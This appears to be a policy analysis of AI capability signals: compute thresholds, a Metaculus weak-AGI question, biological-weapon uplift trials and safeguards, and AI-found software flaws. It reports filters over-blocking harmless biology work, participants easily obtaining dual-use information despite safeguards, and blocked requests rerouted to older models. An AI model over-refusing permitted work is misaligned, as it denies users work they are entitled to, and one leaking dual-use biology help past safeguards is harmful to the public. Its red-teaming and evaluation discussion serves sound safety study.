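A developer can avoid a compute threshold in several ways. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model instead of starting from scratch, and letting a model do more computation when it answers questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds distillation and splitting a training run across places that report separately.

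It is harder to tell whether a developer has used any of these to escape the law, because each is also a sensible way to save money. Economists looking for tax avoidance check whether unusually many people report incomes just under a tax threshold. The equivalent here would be a cluster of models trained with around 9 × 10^25 operations and few with 1.1 × 10^26, but too few developers publish their training compute for outsiders to check.

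Anthropic's models below the 10^26 threshold are poor evidence that the company was avoiding the law. Kaplan attributes their lower compute to better algorithms, and 机器之心 reports that since June 2026 the company has been calling for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25. A company trying to avoid the law would be unlikely to ask for that. If other developers did deliberately keep their models below the threshold, they would be responding to the law, and only indirectly to the capability that led legislators to pass it.

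### Compute as a first filter

Few defenders of compute thresholds think compute measures danger well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against using the thresholds alone, because they need frequent updating and don't account for how widely people use a model or for the growing share of compute that models use when answering. It concludes that, if governments use them at all, they may work best as an easy initial filter for companies that deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* takes a similar position.

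A compute threshold can work as a filter despite some mistakes if somebody corrects them afterwards. A harmless model above the threshold undergoes some unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model below it is worse, since regulators may never look at that model, and efficiency gains make this mistake more common over time. The Commission's power to designate such models helps only if something else, such as a capability test or an incident, brings them to its attention.

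*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the Commission can change the EU's compute threshold and add new benchmarks through a delegated act, which doesn't need the full approval of Parliament. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, records that the EU amended the Act in 2026, but *Beyond Training* still gave the threshold as 10^25 in September.

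California's November recommendations rely less on the compute threshold. They call for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These are proposals, and SB 53's threshold remains 10^26 operations. Lowering it to 10^25, as Anthropic suggests, would offset about 15 months of efficiency gains at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate. From 2027, SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the agency would have to recommend dividing the threshold by six each year to keep covering the same capability.

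## The Metaculus question on weakly general AI

A forecasting site has less freedom to revise an outdated question than legislators have to revise an outdated compute threshold, because people have already made predictions under the question's old wording. A question that names a particular test can therefore outlast the test. A widely followed question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when the first "weakly general" AI will appear relies on four tests, and the contest behind one of them ended years ago.

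### How a question opens, settles or becomes void

Any logged-in Metaculus user can propose a question. Moderators select proposals and edit their wording, and each selected question then opens for forecasts until its closing date. On a "when" question, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates. The site combines these individual forecasts into a community forecast, giving more weight to recent ones.

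The *resolution criteria* are the rules for settling a question. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, and only its administrators can apply them. The answer to a "when" question is the date when the event met the criteria, even if conclusive evidence arrives later.

Administrators sometimes close a question without an answer and score nobody's forecast, which makes it a *void question*. They mark it "ambiguous" if they can't establish what happened, perhaps because an expected data source has disappeared, and "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question rested on a false assumption or its rules didn't cover what happened. Unclear wording is common enough that Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, present their system's rate of about 96% unambiguous questions, which is higher than Metaculus's,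 as an achievement.

Losing a source doesn't always void a question, because administrators try to replace a defunct source with a "functional equivalent" unless the criteria forbid it. A missing source can also produce a wrong answer. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on the betting site Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department refused to comment, citing national security, and the site settled the question as "no". A later count of launches based on the site's settled questions would have left this one out.

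### Four tests for one system

The Metaculus question is about when the first weakly general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". To qualify, a single system has to pass four tests: a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, a set of Winograd schemas, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

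A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can interpret only if they know something about the world. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a tally shared in March by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. The tally lists GPT-3 as having passed the Winograd test and GPT-4 as having passed the SAT test. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics. Anyone with access to a model can repeat both tests on old questions and publish the result, but they have little reason to, because models already score near the maximum. A model may also have seen the questions in training.

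The Turing test is much harder to arrange. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, an online essay from 2023, the traditional Loebner final had four judges, four programs, four people and four rounds. In each round, each judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program that fooled half the judges would win the silver medal, but none ever did.

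According to the essay, this is the hardest of the four tests because the judges can adapt. If a program plays chess badly, for example, a judge can keep asking about chess. The program also has to hide its strengths. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the contest's lesser prize several times, points out that someone who instantly gives Norway's exact population doesn't seem human.

In his tally, Mollick counts GPT-4.5 as having passed the Turing test. In the best-known experiment with that model, which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. But the conversations lasted five minutes and the judges weren't experts, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.5 could have won the silver medal. Someone would have to recruit expert judges and human competitors to find out whether any current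 model could.

Even then, one contest would prove little. If the judges decide independently, a program they can't tell from a person would fool each judge half the time, so its chance of fooling at least two of the four would be 11/16, or 69%. A much weaker program that fools each judge a quarter of the time would still have a 26% chance.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is the test with the strongest evidence of failure. The player explores an underground temple, collecting keys and avoiding traps, and earns points so rarely that a program learning by trial and error gets little guidance. By 2021, specialised programs could play it better than people, but they couldn't hold a conversation or sit an exam. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, on seven Atari games with rare rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the model identified fetching the key as a goal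 but consistently failed to control the character well enough to do it.

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in later models. The study tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 Atari games, pausing the game while the model chose its next moves. Specialised programs were available for 16 of the games and came first in 14 of them. Players need to judge motion to do things like jump over a rolling skull, and in a separate test with still frames, the general models answered 47% to 74% of questions about motion correctly.

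These results may understate what the newest models can do. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, and 99.9% when the testing software preserved its reasoning between moves. That suggests exploration may no longer be the main obstacle in *Montezuma's Revenge*, although the puzzles don't test the fast reactions the game requires. Anyone with an emulator and access to a model could test it on the game and announce the result.

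The question also requires a single system to pass all four tests, whereas the three that Mollick counts as passed were passed by three different models. A newer model can probably do everything those three could, but someone still has to run all four tests on it. The developer is the obvious candidate, since it has the model and the money, but it would get little credit for passing three old tests and an Atari game. In the online discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible*, one participant guessed that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when anyone would find it worthwhile.

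Companies have announced that AI has become general without using these tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called the release of GPT-6 Astra the start of "the AGI era" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

### Why the Loebner Prize ended

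The best-known contest for chatbots that imitate people ended before chatbots became good at it, so AI's progress did not remove this sign.

The businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored the Loebner Prize from 1991. The BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* reported in 2019 that the funding had ended because he died in 2016. The 2018 contest was the last with expert judges. The chatbot Mitsuku won, but the transcripts show that it was far from good enough for the silver medal. In September 2019 AISB, the British AI society that ran the contest, replaced the judges with members of the public, dropped the human competitors, and combined the event with an art exhibition and chatbot workshops for schoolchildren (AISB, 2019). The contest was not held in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3.

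The programs' weakness probably hurt the contest more than their strength did. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who judged it twice, told the BBC that interest was high in 1991 but soured when the programs proved hopeless. After that, only hobbyists and small companies entered. The prize is therefore an example of obsolescence, meaning the test lapsed for reasons unrelated to the capability. Its sponsor died, and few people cared enough to replace him.

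Later progress might explain why nobody has revived the contest, since a silver medal may seem less interesting once millions of people talk to chatbots every day. There is no direct evidence for this, and it would be closer to saturation than to a response like the one that ended METR's comparison. The chatbots' abilities would not prevent anyone willing to pay for judges from holding the contest again.

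Metaculus's companion question about the Loebner silver medal was voided because the contest had ended, so nobody could win the medal however good chatbots became. The void result isn't evidence that AI failed the test, or that it passed so easily that the organisers gave up. No forecaster was scored, whether they had expected an early win or none for decades.

The Atari test has a different history. Researchers shifted their attention from game-playing programs to language models because language models worked well, so AI progress contributed to the loss of interest. But the reason they abandoned *Montezuma's Revenge* was not that a general system had mastered it, and they still use Atari games. The benchmark that Fu and colleagues published in November 2026 leaves out *Montezuma's Revenge*, probably because they wanted games whose controls and scoring a person could work out from a 30-second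 clip. They avoided games with sparse feedback for the same reason.

The question may also still be open because AI can't yet pass. GPT-4o was tested on Montezuma's Revenge in 2025 and failed, and nothing published since shows a general model completing the game. But forecasters expected success fairly soon. In November 2025, the community estimate for Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which requires learning the game in under 30 minutes, was 29 April 2026.

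### What the forecast measures

Metaculus's weakly general AI question was still open in October 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters. The median date was 3 September 2027, almost ten months earlier than the June median of 23 June 2028. The middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029.

About a quarter of the probability therefore lay on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their predictions. Others may have thought an existing system already qualified and that the administrators would eventually agree.

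The forecast is for the date when a pass is publicly announced, which can be long after AI gains the abilities. Suppose a system that can pass all four tests already exists, and each year there is the same chance that someone will run all four on it and publish the results.

| Chance each year that someone runs and publishes all four tests | Median wait for a documented pass |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5 months |
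| 50% | 1 year |
| 20% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years |

A forecaster who thinks AI will gain the abilities in September 2027 and be tested immediately would give the same median date as one who thinks AI had them in September 2026 and that testing takes about a year. The median's ten-month shift between June and October is just as hard to interpret, because forecasters may have raised their estimate of AI's abilities, or they may have come to expect that someone would run the tests.

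The delay can distort other forecasts too. On another Metaculus question, forecasters predict the number of months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and their median in October was 28.1. Suppose a system can pass the four tests in January 2027, nobody documents a pass until January 2029, and superintelligent AI arrives in May 2029. The real gap is 28 months, but the question would resolve to four because it would count from the documented pass. Someone who read that answer as a measure of AI progress would think progress had been seven times as fast as it was.

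### Rewriting the question

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise question writers to plan for what happens if a source stops publishing, and to check whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say if the event had happened. If not, the wording is too vague. A named test such as the Loebner silver medal is precise enough, but it can't be used once the contest ends. Asking about a capability instead, such as "can pass for a person", avoids that problem but is too vague by itself. A better question would name the capability and list the tests that count as evidence of it.

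Because Metaculus strongly discourages changes to open questions, this would have to be a new question alongside the old one. It could have the following rules:

1. The question is about a single AI system that can pass for a person under expert questioning, understand everyday sentences, solve school mathematics and learn an unfamiliar video game. The developer may not switch models between tests, and the rules specify what software may assist the model.
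2. For conversation, a contest in the format of the Loebner finals takes priority. If nobody has held one in the past year, a published study with 20 expert judges and 25-minute conversations counts instead.
3. For games, *Montezuma's Revenge* takes priority. If nobody has published a result for a leading model in the past year, *Pitfall* counts instead, followed by *Private Eye*. Both are Atari games with similarly rare rewards.
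4. For sentences and mathematics, new questions written to match the old tests take priority over published ones, which the model may have memorised.
5. If nobody has run any of the listed tests for one of the abilities by a fixed date, a panel of three named experts decides from other public evidence whether a system has it.
6. The answer gives two dates, one for the first documented pass and one for the panel's estimate of when a system first had all the abilities.

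The pass mark needs to be chosen as carefully as the tests. If a program must fool at least half of 20 judges, one that nobody could tell from a person would still fail about 41% of the time. If it must fool only eight, that program passes 87% of the time, while the weaker program, which fools each judge a quarter of the time, passes only 10% of the time. Both pass rates are better than in the four-judge contest, where they are 69% and 26%.

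The order of the substitutes also has to be fixed before anyone knows the results, because some are much harder than others. If the five-minute experiment counted, an AI system passed the conversation test in 2025. A stricter substitute would give a much later date. In October 2025, the community estimate for Metaculus's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029. An administrator who chose a "functional equivalent" afterwards could therefore move the answer by about four years.

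A panel can follow the intention behind a question when its wording no longer fits, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's decision as well as AI's progress. Gil describes a bet from 2016 on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured animal products for less than $100. Near the deadline, it was unclear what "restaurant", "regularly" and "sells" meant. An arbiter had to decide, and even the arbiter wasn't sure the decision was right. Three experts would have more to disagree about if they had to decide whether an untested chatbot could fool a judge for 25 minutes.

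Metaculus would also have to make an exception to its rules. It normally rejects questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to settle, and under its *Question checklist*, the answer should come from a third party's publication or the administrators' own judgement. But for questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to settle them. A question with 1,800 forecasters seems a reasonable candidate.

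A second question should cover whether anyone will run the tests. Suppose forecasters think there is a 30% chance that someone will document a pass during 2027, and a 40% chance that someone will run all the tests on a leading model that year. A documented pass requires the tests, so the forecasts imply a 75% chance of a pass if somebody runs them. The 30% figure is then low mostly because forecasters doubt that anyone will run the tests. The second question separates that doubt from doubt about the model's capability, and so plays the same role as the contract on a bank rescue does for a supervisor.

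Metaculus already has a format for this, the conditional pair. Forecasters would predict whether a system will pass if someone runs the tests, and separately whether it will pass if nobody does. If nobody runs them, the site annuls the first prediction, but the question about testing still resolves as "no", so there is a record that nobody ran the tests. The 75% wouldn't necessarily apply to a year without testing, because developers may run the tests only on models they expect to pass.

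## Biological weapons thresholds and precautionary safeguards

Hardly anyone has a reason to run the four old tests in Metaculus's question, but Anthropic and OpenAI have a reason to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, because both have promised stronger safeguards if they could. In 2025 each company added those safeguards before it knew the answer, which left it with less need to find out. In September 2026 Anthropic still found it hard to say whether its models had crossed the threshold it had acted on sixteen months earlier.

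### How a company tests for dangerous help

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes Anthropic's tests, which focus on biology because a pandemic could do the most damage.

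The simplest tests measure knowledge. A model answers questions, and researchers compare its score with experts' scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model earlier than Claude Opus 4, had already beaten that, so Anthropic considered the test saturated. On another set of 33 questions that dealt more directly with weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, well short of the 27 that Anthropic had chosen as its level of concern.

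In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. Biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days asking the models for help with difficult problems, using versions with and without safeguards. They then judged, with no set pass mark, whether releasing each model without stronger protection would meaningfully raise the risk.

An uplift trial matches the threshold's wording most closely because it compares what people achieve with and without the model, but it is much harder to run than other tests.

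Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which are easy enough that a model that fails them is probably safe, from rule-in tests, which are hard enough that passing shows the model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests usually involve a trial with people. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. As with the easy evaluations Karnofsky describes, a high score on them means the model can no longer be presumed safe, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

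### The decision on Claude Opus 4

For its uplift trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

| What participants could use | Average score | Relative to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
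| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic's threat analysis set the limit of acceptable risk at a ratio of 2.8 and the threshold for significant additional risk at 5. Opus 4's result was below both, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out the capability. That was reasonable given how small the groups were. The scores for the internet and Opus 4 groups each had a margin of 13 percentage points, and at the extremes of both margins, the ratio ranges from about 1.3 to 6.3.

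The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks that it carried out by itself, and a score above 0.80 counted as evidence that it had the capability. The red-teamers found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Every participant in the uplift trial made at least one critical mistake.

The trial could not have confirmed the capability by Anthropic's own standard. Scores were capped at 100% and the internet group scored 25%, so the AI-assisted group could score at most four times as high. Anthropic's alternative standard was a raw gain of 0.8. If that means 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to meet, because the largest possible gain was 75. Even a perfect score would have shown only that people could write a good plan. Anthropic acknowledges that written plans are a weak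 proxy for the ability to make a weapon, which also takes materials, persistence and laboratory skill.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Separate AI systems monitor what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of dangerous material. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to run it without those filters. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed this protection. Its policy still called for the safeguards, because they applied to any model that the company had not shown to be far enough below the threshold.

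Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two further reasons for activating the safeguards. The company wanted to have them ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. It also observed that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary.

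### OpenAI's rating and the later models

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had already announced that it expected upcoming models to reach that level when it launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product to get the rating. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition, and that it was applying the High rating to the launch as a precaution.

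OpenAI may have had less evidence than Anthropic. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), published the same month, compared seven AI companies and listed an uplift trial for only Anthropic.

Neither company has lowered its guard since. Anthropic's current policy calls the novice threshold CB-1 and limits it to chemical and biological weapons.

| Date | Model | The company's position on help for novices |
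|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Not determined, but safeguards applied |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Difficult to say with full confidence, but treated as over the threshold |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Still difficult to say, with the same safeguards |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Rated High |

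The last row comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI still tests for the High level, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biological evaluations for High and for Critical, the level above it.

### Less reason to finish measuring

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says it may no longer analyse in detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the question is "less load-bearing for our overall assessment of risk" if the safeguards are already in place. In the September card, Anthropic adds that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

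It can make sense for a company to apply safeguards before it knows whether a model is dangerous. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be, on average, 50 times as bad as applying them. The company should then use safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. If it puts that chance at 30%, and a trial would either lower it to 10% or raise it to 70%, it should keep the safeguards either way. The trial wouldn't help the company make that decision, although the difference between 10% and 70% would matter a great deal to a forecaster or a legislator.

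Safeguards that annoy customers could give a company a reason to reassess what its model can do. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85% in August, because the filters had been stopping too much harmless work. It still blocked research with possible harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic relieved the pressure by making the filters more precise, which did not require it to determine what the model could do.

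Anthropic has continued to run trials. *Section 2*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes another virology trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6.

Much of the effort has moved to the next threshold, CB-2, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In one exercise with Mythos 5, six biologists each teamed up with a specialist in using AI, and each team planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease expert beat all three teams that had one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with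 a plant-disease expert did slightly better.

Every team in these exercises had the model, so the results show how far AI closes the gap between generalists and specialists, but not how much it helps either group. In place of a comparison group, Anthropic asked graders how long the Mythos 5 plans would have taken without AI. They estimated 40 to 95 working days, compared with the 16 hours the teams had. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 depends mostly on weaknesses that red-teamers found in the model.

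Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, though it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It added new safeguards against advanced biological research anyway. If later models get closer to CB-2, the company will again have safeguards in place before it knows for certain whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Some of the uncertainty would exist without safeguards. Knowledge tests saturated because models improved, and trials with people were always slow. Anthropic also withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders with less to check. Early safeguards let the company leave the question open, but they only partly explain why it was hard to answer.

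### What the released model shows

Safeguards also change what outsiders can learn by testing a model. Since June 2026 Anthropic has released its strongest models in pairs. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable 5's filters blocked a biology request, some Claude apps automatically passed it to an older Opus model. These apps recorded the switch, but a researcher who overlooked it would have scored the wrong model.

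Safeguards do not hide every warning sign. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. This figure is self-reported, and the tasks took place on a computer.

A company can keep safeguards from hiding a model's capabilities by testing a version without them, as Anthropic did for its uplift trials. Anthropic found that this version still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, though not often enough to change the conclusions. Outsiders can run such tests only if the company lets them.

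The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on 2 December 2026 by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, describes tests on several versions of OpenAI's model, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found mixed changes compared with earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. It also found that an early version with its external filters turned off rarely refused requests it should have refused, which OpenAI corrected before release. Testing only the finished product would have shown refusals throughout and revealed little about the underlying model.

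Even this kind of access shows only how the model performs on benchmarks, not what a novice could do with it in a laboratory.

### Trials with novices in a laboratory

Until 2025, hands-on laboratory trials were very small. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one the company ran in 2024 with eight people. The company found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic therefore helped fund a much larger study.

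Active Site, a nonprofit, ran that study between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled virus production. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, on devices that blocked AI tools. Only four people in the internet-only group reported using AI for the study, so this trial still had a comparison group that worked mostly without AI.

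The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though that difference could have been due to chance. A higher share of people with AI also reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

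So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Some participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

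The result was very different in Zhang's study, where novices answered biology questions on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. AI can evidently help novices do well on written tasks, as it did in Anthropic's planning trial, and still be of limited use to them in the laboratory.

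Active Site's trial included Opus 4. The results suggest that Opus 4 may not have needed the ASL-3 safeguards, but they can't establish this. Participants could switch freely between models, and the trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps. The models were also more than six months old when the results came out in February 2026.

In an essay on the trial, METR (2026) describes this delay as a basic mismatch with release schedules, since companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it. The trial took eight weeks, during which four new leading models came out, and a team of four had spent more than a year preparing it. It cost $1.9 million, comparable to a major biology benchmark. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from any release, to check whether the quicker tests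 can be trusted.

### Precaution and the public record

Companies can fairly reply that a tripwire is meant to prompt action under uncertainty. Harm from a biological weapon could be enormous and irreversible, whereas a company can remove a filter in an afternoon. METR argues in its essay that good safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger will not have them in time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence and calls this kind of precaution essential.

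This seems right as an argument for switching the safeguards on, but it doesn't explain why the question should stay open for a year and a half afterwards. In the meantime, forecasters have no result to check their predictions against. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and biology experts before and after Active Site's results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median respondent had expected 27% of the participants with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure.

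Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. Respondents could use a number from a completed trial, even a weak one, to revise their estimates. The statement "We cannot rule it out" would have been much harder to use, because it is compatible with either result.

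The same facts could give a forecasting question different answers, depending on what it counts as evidence. Suppose a question written in 2024 had asked when a leading company's model would first be able to give novices significant help towards a biological weapon. If switching on the safeguards counted, the answer would be May 2025. If the company had to confirm that its model had crossed the threshold, no Anthropic model would have met that condition by September 2026. If the question required a significant result in a laboratory trial, Active Site's study would have counted against an early date.

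Lawmakers would have a similar problem if they based a rule on what companies have done. They could require safeguards for any model that scores as well as Opus 4 did, but nobody has established that a ratio of 2.53 on a written plan corresponds to real danger. They could instead require safeguards whenever a company can't rule the danger out, but whether it can depends on its tests as well as its models. A company with easy tests would need safeguards early, and one that barely tested could claim the requirement never applied to it.

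## Software flaws and cyberattacks after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic never settled whether its models could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it was much more definite about software. On 7 April 2026 it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Counts of flaws and attacks still rose over the rest of the year, though by very different amounts, so responses don't always remove the signs of a capability.

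### Defenders first

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes who got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it to look for flaws in their own products and in software they depend on. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software could do the same. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

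The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long and feared that some people would not use them safely, so it restricted access to give defenders a head start. In October the company widened access to its strongest models, with three tiers for qualifying security professionals.

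Benchmark results also showed the capability directly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. These scores don't depend on whether attacks happen, although the benchmark is nearing saturation.

### What a count of attacks can show

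Counting harms is a poor way to measure an AI model's capability when defenders have the same model as attackers. A model that could find a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the software's developer, who may fix it first. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts in a year and 10% succeed. The next year could go in several ways.

| What happens | Attempts | Share that succeed | Successful attacks |
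|---|---|---|---|
| AI is no help to attackers | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| AI quadruples attempts, and defenders use it to fix most flaws in time | 4,000 | 2.5% | 100 |
| AI quadruples attempts, and defenders fix few flaws in time | 4,000 | 8% | 320 |

Someone who sees only the number of successful attacks can't tell whether AI is weak or patching is good. If defenders did even better and only 1% of attempts succeeded, the number would fall to 40 even though AI had made attackers far more active. An observer who then called the warnings exaggerated would make the mistake behind the preparedness paradox.

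As long as restricting a model keeps it from attackers, the number of attempted attacks reflects the tools they can get, which may be much less capable than the best that exist.

### Twice as many flaws

By 13 November, the security-data company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. FIRST, an international association of security teams, had predicted 66,000 for the year. The count passed that figure in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

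Each of these flaws is an entry in CVE, a public catalogue. Somebody had to look for each flaw, find it and report it, so the total depends on people's effort as well as on AI's ability. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to searches with AI, but more people are also searching. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), flaw reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, quadrupled in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, while the number of people filing them more than doubled. Reports per person therefore less than doubled, and the rest of the increase came from new reporters. All of this happened before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

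Defenders' use of AI made this sign stronger. Published flaws in Google's Chrome browser rose by 563%, and VulnCheck suspects that a combination of Mythos and Google's own models caused the rise, though it found no firm confirmation. A rising count is good evidence that AI helps people find flaws, but much weaker evidence of danger. Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that the number of fixes in an update is a misleading measure because some flaws are far easier to exploit than others.

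### The share that attackers exploit

VulnCheck also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At a constant 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws would have about doubled between the two years, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222.

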